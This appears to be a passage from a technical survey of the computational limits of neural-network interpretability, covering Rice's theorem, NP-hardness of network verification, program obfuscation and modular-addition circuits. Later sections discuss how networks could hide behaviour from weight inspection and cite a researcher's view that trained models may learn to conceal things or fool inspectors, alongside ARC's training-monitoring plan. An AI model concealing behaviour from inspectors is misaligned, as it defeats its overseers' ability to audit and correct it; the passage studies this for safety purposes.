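Some writers have applied Rice's theorem too broadly to AI systems. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used it to argue that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary machine would harm humans. Fox's *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* objects that many traits people want in a machine are not properties of the function it computes.

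If containment means that a machine does not leak dangerous information, then it is an intensional property, and Rice's theorem does not apply to it. Any contained machine M can be modified to write a secret into its memory and erase it before doing exactly what M does. The modified machine computes the same function as M, but someone watching its memory could read the secret. Fox makes a similar argument about speed, which is also intensional. A self-driving bus that takes too long to choose between braking and swerving will crash whatever it decides, so a moral machine must also be reasonably fast.

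The objection is right about the theorem's scope, but it doesn't show that these traits are decidable. "Runs in polynomial time" is intensional and undecidable, as Program V showed. Containment probably is too. A program could run M on w and then print a secret only if M halts. If simulating M reveals nothing by itself, the program is contained exactly when M never halts, so a test for containment would solve the halting problem. Fox also suspects that containment is undecidable, and claims only that Rice's theorem doesn't prove it.

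Rice's theorem can also limit work on mechanisms when the goal involves outputs. Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, propose a test of whether a neuroscientist has understood a network. The neuroscientist must supply a short program that takes a desired input-output behaviour and returns the smallest set of changes to the network that would produce it, where each change alters what one node computes at one moment. Using Rice's theorem, they prove that no general procedure can produce such a program for every network, even with full knowledge of the network's wiring and every node's function. Their definition lets nodes store symbols from an infinite set of real numbers; with a finite set, the network would have finitely many states.

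### Counting the inputs

If a network accepts finitely many inputs and always halts, we can run it on all of them and write down a table of its outputs. Every extensional property of the network is a property of that table. So if we can tell whether a table has one of these properties, we can decide whether the network has it.

Testing every input is practical for a small enough network. One that reads four tokens from a vocabulary of 64 has 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and testing them all at a thousand per second takes less than five hours. With ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^47 inputs, and a computer that tested a billion per second would need about 3 × 10^30 years.

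White-box access may allow a method faster than trying every input. Complexity theory shows how much faster a general method could be, usually by comparing one problem with others. A problem is in *NP* if every yes answer has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in polynomial time. "Does this network ever output 1?" is in NP if we can run the network quickly, because an input that produces a 1 is a certificate. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. A problem is in *coNP* if every no answer has such a certificate. Verification is in coNP because a single bad input proves that a network fails.

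### Why checking a network is hard in general

3-SAT is the standard NP-complete problem. Each clause of a 3-SAT formula joins three variables or their negations with "or", as in "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of 0s and 1s to the variables makes every clause true.

A ReLU network can contain any such formula. For each clause j, let sⱼ be the number of its three parts that are true. In the example, sⱼ = x₁ + x₂ + (1 − x₃). Give the network one hidden unit per clause, and add up the units:

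u = Σⱼ max(0, 1 − sⱼ).

Each unit outputs 1 if its clause is false and 0 if the clause is true, so u is the number of false clauses. If the network outputs 1 when u = 0 and 0 otherwise, then it outputs 1 on some input exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast method for checking whether ReLU networks ever output 1 would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and so every other problem in NP.

This construction assumes that inputs are 0 or 1. If inputs can be any number from 0 to 1, setting them all to ½ makes every sⱼ equal to 1.5 and u equal to 0, whether or not the formula has a solution. To prevent this, we can add xᵢ − max(0, 2xᵢ − 1) to u for each input. This term is 0 when xᵢ is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

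Guy Katz and colleagues published the best-known version of this result in 2017. It states that deciding whether a ReLU network has a real-valued input that satisfies one set of linear inequalities and produces an output that satisfies another is NP-complete. In 2021 Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer. The problem is in NP because each ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs 0. Given this on-off pattern, which serves as the certificate, the network reduces to a linear function, and linear programming can quickly find a suitable input or show that none exists. A network with N units has up to 2^N such patterns.

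*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares three kinds of classifier that take n bits and output 0 or 1. The first is a decision diagram, a generalised decision tree that tests one bit at a time and never tests the same bit twice on one path. The second is a perceptron, a network with no hidden layers. The third is a ReLU network with any number of layers and rational weights.

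| Question about the classifier | Decision diagram | Perceptron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k bits of this input change the answer? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these bits of the input settle the answer, whatever the others are? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most k bits that settles the answer? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
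| With some bits fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give 1? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Σ₂ᵖ is a class above NP. For the third question, a certificate would be a set of k bits, but checking that those bits determine the answer is itself coNP-complete. #P is the class of problems of counting certificates rather than deciding whether one exists.

All four questions are extensional, but their difficulty depends on how the function is represented. The first takes polynomial time for a function given as a decision diagram, while no fast general method is known for functions given as ReLU networks. Computability theorists found almost no use for a program's text beyond its length, but the form of that text can greatly affect how long it takes to answer a question about the function.

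### Rice's theorem for Boolean circuits

A *Boolean circuit* is a fixed arrangement of logic gates that computes a function of bits. Many circuits can compute the same function, just as many programs can. Bernd Borchert and Frank Stephan used this parallel to look for a version of Rice's theorem about computational difficulty. They considered *counting properties*, which depend only on how many inputs make the circuit output 1, such as "never outputs 1" and "outputs 1 on an even number of inputs".

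They proved that every non-trivial counting property is hard for a class called UP, the problems in NP for which each yes answer has exactly one certificate. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, by Lane Hemaspaandra and Jörg Rothe, extended this to problems in NP for which the number of certificates never exceeds some constant. Hardness for UP is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness, because UP might be a smaller class. A non-trivial counting property is known to be coNP-hard if only finitely many counts have it, as with "never outputs 1", and NP-hard if all but finitely many counts have it.

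These results carry over to ReLU networks with bits as inputs, because a few units can imitate each gate. For example, max(0, x + y − 1) computes the "and" of x and y. But the parallel with Rice's theorem is only partial because, as with programs that always halt, some non-trivial extensional properties are easy to check. For example, we can check whether a circuit outputs 1 when every input bit is 0 by running it once.

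### Finding network circuits

A similar construction applies to claims about a network's components. Suppose the 3-SAT network above has an additional final unit, v = max(0, 1 − u), as its output, which is 1 when every clause is true and 0 otherwise. Ablating v by setting it to 0 changes the output on some input exactly when the formula has a solution. Deciding whether ablating a component changes the output on any input is therefore NP-complete for networks of this kind.

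Interpretability researchers usually ask an easier question, whether ablating a component changes the outputs on a chosen set of test prompts. They can answer it by running the network twice on each prompt. Finding the smallest circuit that preserves the behaviour on those prompts is harder because there are so many candidates. A model with 144 attention heads has 2^144, or about 2 × 10^43, sets of heads. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied many formal versions of this search in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). They found that many versions are intractable for multilayer perceptrons, some even when an approximate answer is enough, but that some less ambitious versions can be solved efficiently.

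### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness alone doesn't determine how slow the best method must be, so researchers have often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It states that for some constant c > 0, every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. The construction above turns such a formula into a network with n inputs, so if ETH is true, checking networks with n inputs also takes exponential time in the worst case.

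ETH is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, found by its model, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another. Both come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives OpenAI's bound for a formula with n variables and m clauses as

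(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, which contradicts ETH. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is therefore also false, because it implies ETH. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported another simplification a month later.

Exponential lower bounds that relied on ETH, including those for checking networks, are therefore no longer supported. They may still be true, but they need a different argument. The NP-hardness results still hold because they only relate problems to one another and don't rely on ETH. The new algorithms are far from polynomial, so it remains open whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm.

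OpenAI's bound has no practical effect on checking networks for now. If we ignore the constant in the bound and use logarithms to base 2, the factor log log n / √log n is 1 at n = 2^16 and still 0.66 at n = 2^100. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using the settings in OpenAI's paper, that the algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables or clauses, which is too many for any computer to store.

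This approach is also limited in principle for large networks. Fortnow's post mentions Bernardo Subercaseaux's observation that the saving extends to every problem in NP, but the exponent then depends on T, the time needed to check a certificate. For a language model, T is at least the time of a forward pass, which takes many millions of operations. A ten-token prompt contains only about 156 bits, so trying all 2^156 prompts would be faster, though neither method is feasible.

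### Worst cases and trained networks

All these hardness results concern the worst case. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time method can check every ReLU network, but one might still handle nearly all the networks that people train. The proofs use networks whose weights encode an arbitrary 3-SAT formula, and there is no evident reason why training would produce such networks. 3-SAT is likewise NP-complete, yet engineers routinely solve very large formulas that come from checking hardware and software. Dantsin and Wolpert make the same point about their own theorem, noting that undecidability has not prevented people from building verified software.

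None of this shows that trained networks are easy to check. A network trained on a hard enough task might contain hard problems, and someone who wanted to hide a behaviour could deliberately build in a hard problem. How hard a particular network is to check is an empirical question that depends on what structure a method can find and use.

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives an example where the structure was enough to determine which inputs a system can ignore without changing any of its decisions. For a Boolean circuit, checking this for even one input is coNP-complete. Simas then examines a handwritten-digit classifier that reads sixteen blocks of an image, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction on 510 test images, but fifteen were necessary across all 4^16 (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs. For each of the four extra blocks,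 Simas found two inputs that differ only in that block and receive different predictions.

Simas didn't need to run the classifier 4.3 billion times, because the classifier is a decision tree. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, defined by a range of allowed values for every block, and all inputs in the box get the same prediction. Simas could therefore test whether a set of blocks is enough to determine the prediction by comparing the leaves in pairs. If two leaves with different predictions overlap on every block in the set, then inputs with the same values on those blocks can get different predictions, so the set is not enough. A ReLU network also divides its inputs into regions, one for each on-off pattern of its units that some input produces, but there can be exponentially many regions, and they are not listed in the weights.

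## Can weights reveal more than running the network, within realistic computing limits?

Rice's theorem and the results of Hoyrup and Rojas show that, with unlimited time, reading a program reveals almost nothing more than running it. A time limit changes the comparison, because an observer can then run the program on only a tiny share of its inputs. Suppose a Boolean circuit takes n bits and we want to know whether it ever outputs 1. If we can only run the circuit (black-box access), this takes on the order of 2^n runs in the worst case, because only one input might produce a 1, and it could be any of them. If we can also read the circuit (white-box access), nobody has proved that the task must take nearly that long, as Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues point out in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (2017).

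Cryptographers have studied this comparison most closely. They call a procedure *efficient* if it runs in polynomial time, and they allow it to make random choices.

### Virtual black boxes

An *obfuscator* is a compiler that turns a program into a disguised program for the same function. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2012), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, a paper they first presented in 2001, defined the ideal version. A *virtual black-box* obfuscator O makes a Boolean circuit C at most polynomially larger, and for every efficient reader A there is an efficient simulator S such that

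|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(|C|) = 1]| ≤ ε(|C|).

The reader A takes the disguised code as input and outputs one bit. The simulator S can only run C on inputs of its choice, and is also given C's size, |C|. The error ε must be *negligible*, meaning it eventually shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. Anyone with limited time can therefore learn nothing from the code that they could not learn from queries and the size.

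The definition limits A to one bit of output because a longer output would make the ideal trivially impossible to achieve. A could print the disguised program, and no simulator can write a program for a function that is hard to learn from queries.

Such an obfuscator would be very useful, for example in encryption. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman suggested scrambling an encryption program so that anyone could run it but nobody could work out from its code how to decrypt messages.

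### A scaled-down Rice's theorem

Barak and colleagues also asked whether Rice's theorem has a counterpart for efficient procedures. A Boolean circuit's output on one fixed input is easy to check, but that takes only black-box access. They therefore conjectured that if an efficient procedure can decide an extensional property by reading a Boolean circuit, another can decide it using only black-box access and the circuit's size. They called this a scaled-down Rice's theorem, and later papers call it the Black-Box Hypothesis.

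The existence of a virtual black-box obfuscator O would prove the conjecture. A decider for the property would give the same correct answer on O(C) as on C, because O(C) computes the same function as C and the property is extensional. By the definition above, a simulator could then get that answer from queries.

The conjecture would also imply that P and NP differ. If P equaled NP, anyone who could read a Boolean circuit's code could quickly determine whether the circuit ever outputs 1, which takes exponentially many queries without the code.

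### A program that gives itself away

Barak and colleagues proved that no general virtual black-box obfuscator exists. Their proof starts with two random k-bit strings, α and β, and two programs that contain them.

```
Program E                     Program F

input x                       input the text of a program p
if x = α: return β            run p on α
otherwise: return 0           if the result is β: return 1
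                              otherwise: return 0
```

F also returns 0 if p takes too long. Let E₀ be a program that always returns 0.

1. Someone who has code for E and F, however well disguised, can run F on the code of E. The result is 1.
2. If the first program is E₀ instead, the same test returns 0, unless β happens to consist of zeros.
3. Someone with only black-box access sees E return 0 on every input except α. With k = 128, a trillion queries have a chance of about 3 × 10^−27 of hitting α.
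4. Querying F doesn't help either. F returns 0 unless it receives a program that turns α into β, and the observer has no such program to give it.

We can therefore tell E from E₀ using the code but not using queries alone. Combining E and F into one program, with an input bit that selects which one it behaves like, gives a single program that no obfuscator can protect.

The argument needs an extra step for Boolean circuits, because each circuit accepts inputs of only one length and the disguised E may be too long for F. Barak and colleagues replaced F with a helper that works on encrypted bits and keeps the key hidden. The helper outputs an encryption of α. Given two encrypted bits and the name of a logic gate, it returns the gate's output, also encrypted. Given an encryption of β, it returns α. A reader who has the code of E can use the helper to run E gate by gate on the encrypted α, then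 submit the resulting encrypted β to get α. An observer without the code doesn't know which gates to apply.

This version assumes the existence of *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Any efficient virtual black-box obfuscator would itself provide a one-way function, so the proof rules out efficient obfuscators without any assumption.

The leak becomes complete if, on input α, the program also returns the helper's source code and a random string γ. Anyone who holds *any* program for this function can then reconstruct the original text, in time roughly quadratic in that program's running time. The string γ is an extensional fact, because it is part of the output on α, but an efficient observer with only black-box access cannot tell it from fresh random bits.

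This result strongly supports reading code. When time was unlimited, a program's text was useful for little besides its length, but when time is limited, it reveals facts about outputs that no feasible number of runs would. The reader doesn't need to understand the algorithm or find a readable version of it, because the method treats the code as data to compute with.

The result also applies to simple networks. If factoring is hard, Barak and colleagues' construction works for Boolean circuits with a fixed number of layers of *threshold gates*, which output 1 when at least t of their inputs are 1. Two ReLU units can imitate such a gate, because when s inputs are 1, max(0, s − t + 1) − max(0, s − t) is 1 if s is at least t and 0 otherwise. So the weights of some ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers reveal information that cannot feasibly be obtained by querying the network.

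Alagic, Brakerski and colleagues (2020) stress that these functions are artificial in *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits*, which extends the impossibility to programs disguised as quantum states. Virtual black-box obfuscation works for some simple functions, such as those that return 0 on all inputs but one. But Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014), in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*, showed that code can leak information for many more functions if the reader has suitable side information. Under an assumption about a weaker kind of obfuscation, they proved this for every family of *pseudorandom functions*, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. In one version of their argument, the side information is a locked message that can be opened only with a short program that reproduces the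 function on certain inputs. The code is such a program, and queries alone don't produce one.

### What remains of the conjecture

Barak and colleagues refuted only a version of the conjecture in which the decider may assume that its input comes from the special family, and their refutation assumes that one-way functions exist. It does not extend to the original conjecture because the property "γ starts with 1" is defined only for functions in that family, and an efficient procedure may be unable to tell whether an arbitrary Boolean circuit computes one of them. The procedure can reconstruct a candidate from the family, but it would then have to check that the candidate and the circuit agree on every input, which is a coNP-complete problem in general. Chapman and Williams (2021), in *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, still called the original conjecture a major open problem.

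Chapman and Williams proved versions of it for much weaker readers, such as those made of polynomially many "and", "or" and "not" gates in a fixed number of layers. These readers cannot compute *parity*, which is whether a string y contains an odd number of 1s. Suppose one Boolean circuit has some extensional property and another lacks it. A third circuit can compute the parity of y, then behave like the first circuit if the parity is odd and like the second if it is even. A reader that could detect the property in the third circuit would thereby compute the parity of y, which these readers cannot do. The third circuit resembles Program T in the proof of Rice's theorem. The result has little bearing on interpretability researchers, because their computers are far more powerful than these readers.

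Disproving the conjecture looks hard too. Impagliazzo and colleagues showed that certain kinds of counterexample would give surprisingly small Boolean circuits for deciding whether other Boolean circuits ever output 1. In 2017 they could object that this would contradict a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is false, so that objection no longer holds, but the consequence would still be new because it covers Boolean circuits with n inputs and up to 2^o(n) gates. The saving from the recent algorithms depends on the time needed to check an answer, which here is the number of gates and may be far larger than n.

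### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues proposed a weaker goal that their proof does not rule out. An *indistinguishability obfuscator* must satisfy

|Pr[A(O(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1]| ≤ ε(|C₀|)

for every efficient reader A and every two extensionally equal Boolean circuits C₀ and C₁ of the same size. An efficient reader can't tell which of the two it was that went into the obfuscator.

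A slow obfuscator of this kind can take a circuit C, list all Boolean circuits of the same size in alphabetical order, and return the first that computes the same function as C. It returns the same circuit for C₀ and C₁, so the output contains nothing that distinguishes them. It is hard to get nearly the same effect in polynomial time.

Programs A and B, the loop and the formula for adding the numbers from 1 to n, agree on every 16-bit input. Suppose we write each as a Boolean circuit for 16-bit inputs, pad the smaller one with useless gates until the sizes match, and obfuscate both. The obfuscated circuits still add correctly, but an efficient reader can do essentially no better than chance at telling which one came from the loop. The definition concerns what happens as programs grow, so it gives no guarantee for a pair this small. In the worst case, then, an efficient reader can't recover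 the original algorithm even from complete, working code.

Bitansky and colleagues note that meeting this definition is enough to hide anything that any obfuscator can hide. To see why, let O be an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator and O′ any other obfuscator. If we pad C to the size of O′(C), the two programs are extensionally equal and the same size, so a reader can't tell O(padded C) from O(O′(C)). Anyone who has O′(C) can compute O(O′(C)), so anything a reader can learn from O(padded C) they could also learn from O′(C).

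Indistinguishability obfuscation hides intensional facts about the original program. It doesn't guarantee that extensional facts stay hidden, because C₀ and C₁ share all of them, and it can't hide γ in the earlier example, because any code for the function reveals it. But extensional facts can still be hard to extract from code. Theoretical results show that, under cryptographic assumptions, some networks can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection of the weights detects.

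### The assumptions in late 2026

*Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, by Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai, gave the first construction of indistinguishability obfuscation from widely studied assumptions. It relies on the hardness of four problems, including *learning with errors* (LWE), which is the problem of finding n secret numbers from random linear equations that each contain a small error. Each problem must be *subexponentially hard*, which means roughly that attacks take at least 2^(n^c) steps for some constant c above 0. In 2022 the same researchers removed the need for LWE.

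Several results from the autumn of 2026 bear on these assumptions.

| Result | What it attacks | Effect on the construction |
|---|---|---|
| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | 3-SAT, in slightly less than exponential time | None directly: the time still exceeds 2^(n^c) for every c below 1 |
| Hu's algorithm | Ordinary LWE, for certain sizes of error, in time 2^Θ(n/log log n) | None directly, for the same reason |
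| Smart's attack | LWE with extra algebraic structure | None directly: the construction uses ordinary LWE |
| Anthropic's quantum algorithm | LWE with extra algebraic structure | None directly, for the same reason |

Hu (2026) published the second result in September, in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) worked with ChatGPT to attack LWE with the method used to refute the hypothesis, and found that the attack would be useful only at astronomical sizes.

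Anthropic's result is the most serious for cryptography in general. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Now It Can Be Told* that cryptographers can no longer consider two structured forms of LWE hard for quantum computers, although the algorithm is too slow to use in practice. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise concludes that it does not break lattice-based cryptography, which includes LWE. Jain, Lin and Sahai's construction was never safe from quantum computers, because Shor's algorithm defeats another of its assumptions. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists several other candidates that are intended to be safe from them. One is based on NTRU, another problem about structured lattices, which now needs to be re-examined.

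Nobody has broken the assumptions behind the main construction using ordinary computers, but nobody has proved them either, and they are false if P equals NP. Even then, the original algorithm could be unrecoverable, because a computer could quickly find the alphabetically first equivalent Boolean circuit and substitute it for the original.

The security proof also adds overhead. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Mathematical Proofs of Equivalence*, by Abhishek Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, describes an "input-length barrier" in all known general constructions, meaning that the proof loses a factor exponential in the length of the input. For a ten-token prompt, that factor would be around 10^47, and the designer has to choose much harder underlying problems to make up for it.

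Nobody can yet run these constructions on a useful program. In *Obfuscation (Part II)*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) estimates that the mainstream ones would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. A newer design, diamond iO, is much faster but still infeasible, and it relies on less-tested assumptions.

### Ordinary training and the worst case

Researchers disagree about how much obfuscation matters for networks that people actually train. Some think it is a problem only when someone has tampered with a network. Obfuscators are built deliberately and rely on encryption, whereas ordinary training adjusts weights to reduce errors on examples and doesn't reward disguise or the enormous slowdown that comes with it. Researchers have also recovered parts of trained networks' algorithms, such as the two attention heads that complete repeated sequences.

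A network can be unreadable even if nobody has tried to obscure it. Barak and colleagues joked that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs", and training isn't designed to keep a network tidy. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, goes further and argues that training has optimised a model's weights to look good to people, and "quite possibly to fool us". A safety guarantee would then have to hold even for weights that conceal something.

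The two positions support different claims. A worst-case theorem does little to weaken a researcher's claim about what one network does, if the claim rests on evidence from that network. But a company that promises to detect dangerous behaviour in any model, including weights downloaded from a stranger, must also detect behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient inspection of finished weights can do that. It is harder to judge a capable model that nobody has tampered with but that might have learned to conceal things during training. The theorems show that such concealment is possible, but not how likely it is.

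### Following structure as training adds it

ARC's response is to monitor training instead of relying on the finished weights. An observer who may be unable to recover a program from its obfuscated version would already know the original after watching the whole obfuscation process. ARC hopes to record each new piece of structure as training adds it to the weights. A procedure would use this record to help estimate how often the model will behave catastrophically, and developers would train the model to lower that estimate.

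For example, suppose a model learns that a chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer, and no human knows this. A plan to sell the chemical would look harmless to human inspectors. If the record of training includes this fact, the estimate can account for the damage. ARC thinks extracting all such facts from a finished model would be infeasible, but extracting them during training is probably possible.

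The record might consist of short programs that reproduce the network. ARC's example is AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights. That description is very short, but using it means repeating the entire training run, so ARC suggests adding a series of longer programs that run faster.

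Most of this plan has yet to be developed. ARC has no catalogue of the kinds of structure that training produces, no settled way to write them down, and no full account of what an estimator should do with them. The same researcher says that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". The plan also requires access to the training run, so it can't help an auditor who receives only the finished weights. An auditor who distrusts the developer would need a way to check that the training record is genuine. Even a genuine, complete record might not be enough, because a single training step can change billions of weights by tiny amounts, and nobody has shown that an observer can always recognise new structure among those changes.

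## Do a network's outputs, or its interpretability tests, single out one algorithm?

The Alignment Research Center plans to follow a network through training. Most interpretability researchers instead start from the finished network and infer its algorithm from its outputs and from how those outputs change when they alter its activations. Outputs alone can't identify the algorithm in general, because every computable function can be computed by infinitely many programs. But training might favour one of these programs, and experiments on the activations might rule out the others.

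### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition is the standard test case. It means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p, which is why three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to do this with p = 59. In about a third of their one-layer networks, training had arranged the 59 numbers around circles. On each circle, the number a sits at the point

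E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59

and k is a whole number that differs from circle to circle. Two algorithms can start from this arrangement.

The *clock* algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the angles of the two points. It relies on identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb, so it has to multiply values from one input by values from the other, which attention makes possible. Its score for a candidate answer c is

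cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The *pizza* algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points, which lies inside the circle:

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line, or slice of the pizza, the midpoint is on. It can do this without multiplying the inputs. ReLU units easily compute absolute values, and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, which turns the half-angle in the formula into the full angle. The score is approximately

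|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, is the algorithm's weakness. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so the midpoint doesn't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. With p = 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The networks compensate by using several circles, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one can be closer together on another.

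Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell the algorithms apart. *Gradient symmetricity* compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in E_a and in E_b, and equals 100% if the responses are always the same. The responses match in a pizza, which uses only the sum of the two points, but generally differ in a clock, which multiplies them. *Distance irrelevance* measures how little the correct answer's score depends on a − b. It is the average standard deviation of that score among pairs with the same difference, divided by the standard deviation over all pairs, and should be low for a pizza and high for a clock.

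| Measurement | Network with fixed, uniform attention (pizza) | Network with learned attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

With a single circle left, the first network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the damaged network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. When the researchers gradually moved from fixed to learned attention, the networks changed sharply from pizzas to clocks, with some possible hybrids in between.

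Both kinds of network reach perfect accuracy, so we cannot tell from their answers which algorithm they use. But their scores differ. Distance irrelevance depends only on the inputs and the scores, so anyone with black-box access that includes the scores could measure it. The two networks are extensionally equal if we count only the top answer as the output, but not if we also count the scores.

### Two algorithms or one

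*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) later disputed that these are two algorithms. It presents clocks and pizzas as two implementations of a single, more abstract algorithm, modeled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks' approximate version, the units for each circle narrow the answer to a group of candidates, and the correct answer is in every group. The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of p. On this view, whether two networks share an algorithm depends on the level of description, as it did for the two versions of Euclid's algorithm.

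Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that training does not produce clocks in practice. They find that a unit in the first layer after attention receives an input close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are constants for that unit. This is a sum, with no product of the two inputs. If φ equals ψ in every unit, all these inputs depend only on the sum of the two points E_a and E_b, which is twice the pizza's midpoint. The researchers downloaded the network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock and looked at the units belonging to one circle. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in these units' inputs, and they formed the same disc as in the pizza network. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs were almost indistinguishable on the new measures.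 A distance irrelevance of 0.85 also leaves room for some dependence on a − b in the supposed clocks.

Even with this result, we can't infer the algorithm from a network's answers. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained a design that keeps the two points separate instead of adding them, and its units trace a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in four dimensions. The researchers place all the networks in one family by treating the disc as a flattened torus, but networks that give the same answers still differ in their intermediate values. Experts examining the same weights can also disagree about which algorithm the weights contain, as they do in this dispute and as other researchers have about networks that learn to combine permutations.

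### One picture, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose entire behaviour can be seen in one image. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces an image. Plotting a hidden unit's output at every pixel also produces an image, and these images show how the network builds up the final one.

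Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same skull. The first came from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers rewrote it as an ordinary layered network without changing its computation, then used standard training to produce the second. The bred network's units mostly keep different aspects of the image separate and reuse them where needed. In the trained network, information about a single aspect is scattered over many units and mixed with information about other aspects, which the researchers call a "fractured entangled representation".

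The difference appears when the weights are changed, even though it isn't visible in the original picture. When the researchers varied the weights, networks like the bred one were much better at varying the underlying concepts in the image. Internal structure can therefore affect a network's outputs after further training, even when it doesn't affect its current outputs. However, each of these networks draws only one picture, and the researchers only hypothesize that the finding extends to large language models.

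### Listing every explanation

Interpretability researchers don't rely on outputs alone. They also test their explanations by intervening on the network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether such tests rule out all but one explanation. They chose networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

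They define an explanation as an algorithm built from logic gates, together with a statement of which parts of the network carry out each gate. They tested two ways of finding such an explanation.

The first strategy is to find a circuit in the network and then interpret it. The researchers deleted every possible combination of units and connections and ran what remained as its own network. If it still computed XOR without error, they counted it as a perfect circuit. They then tried to label each of its units with a logic gate. Suppose a unit's activations on the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. The unit computes OR if we count everything above 0.3 as a 1, but AND if we count only values above 0.7. A set of labels is valid if the gates fit together from layer to layer.

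The second strategy starts with an algorithm, such as "(x or y) and not (x and y)", and looks for units that carry its intermediate values. The test is *interchange intervention accuracy*. Let V be an intermediate variable of the algorithm A, such as "x or y", and let U be the units of the network N that supposedly carry it. Take two inputs, a base b and a source s. Run the algorithm on b, but force V to the value it has on s. Then run the network on b, with the activations of U copied from its run on s. The accuracy is the fraction of all pairs for which the two outputs agree:

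IIA(V) = (1/|I|²) · Σ_(b,s ∈ I) 1[A(b with V from s) = N(b with U from s)],

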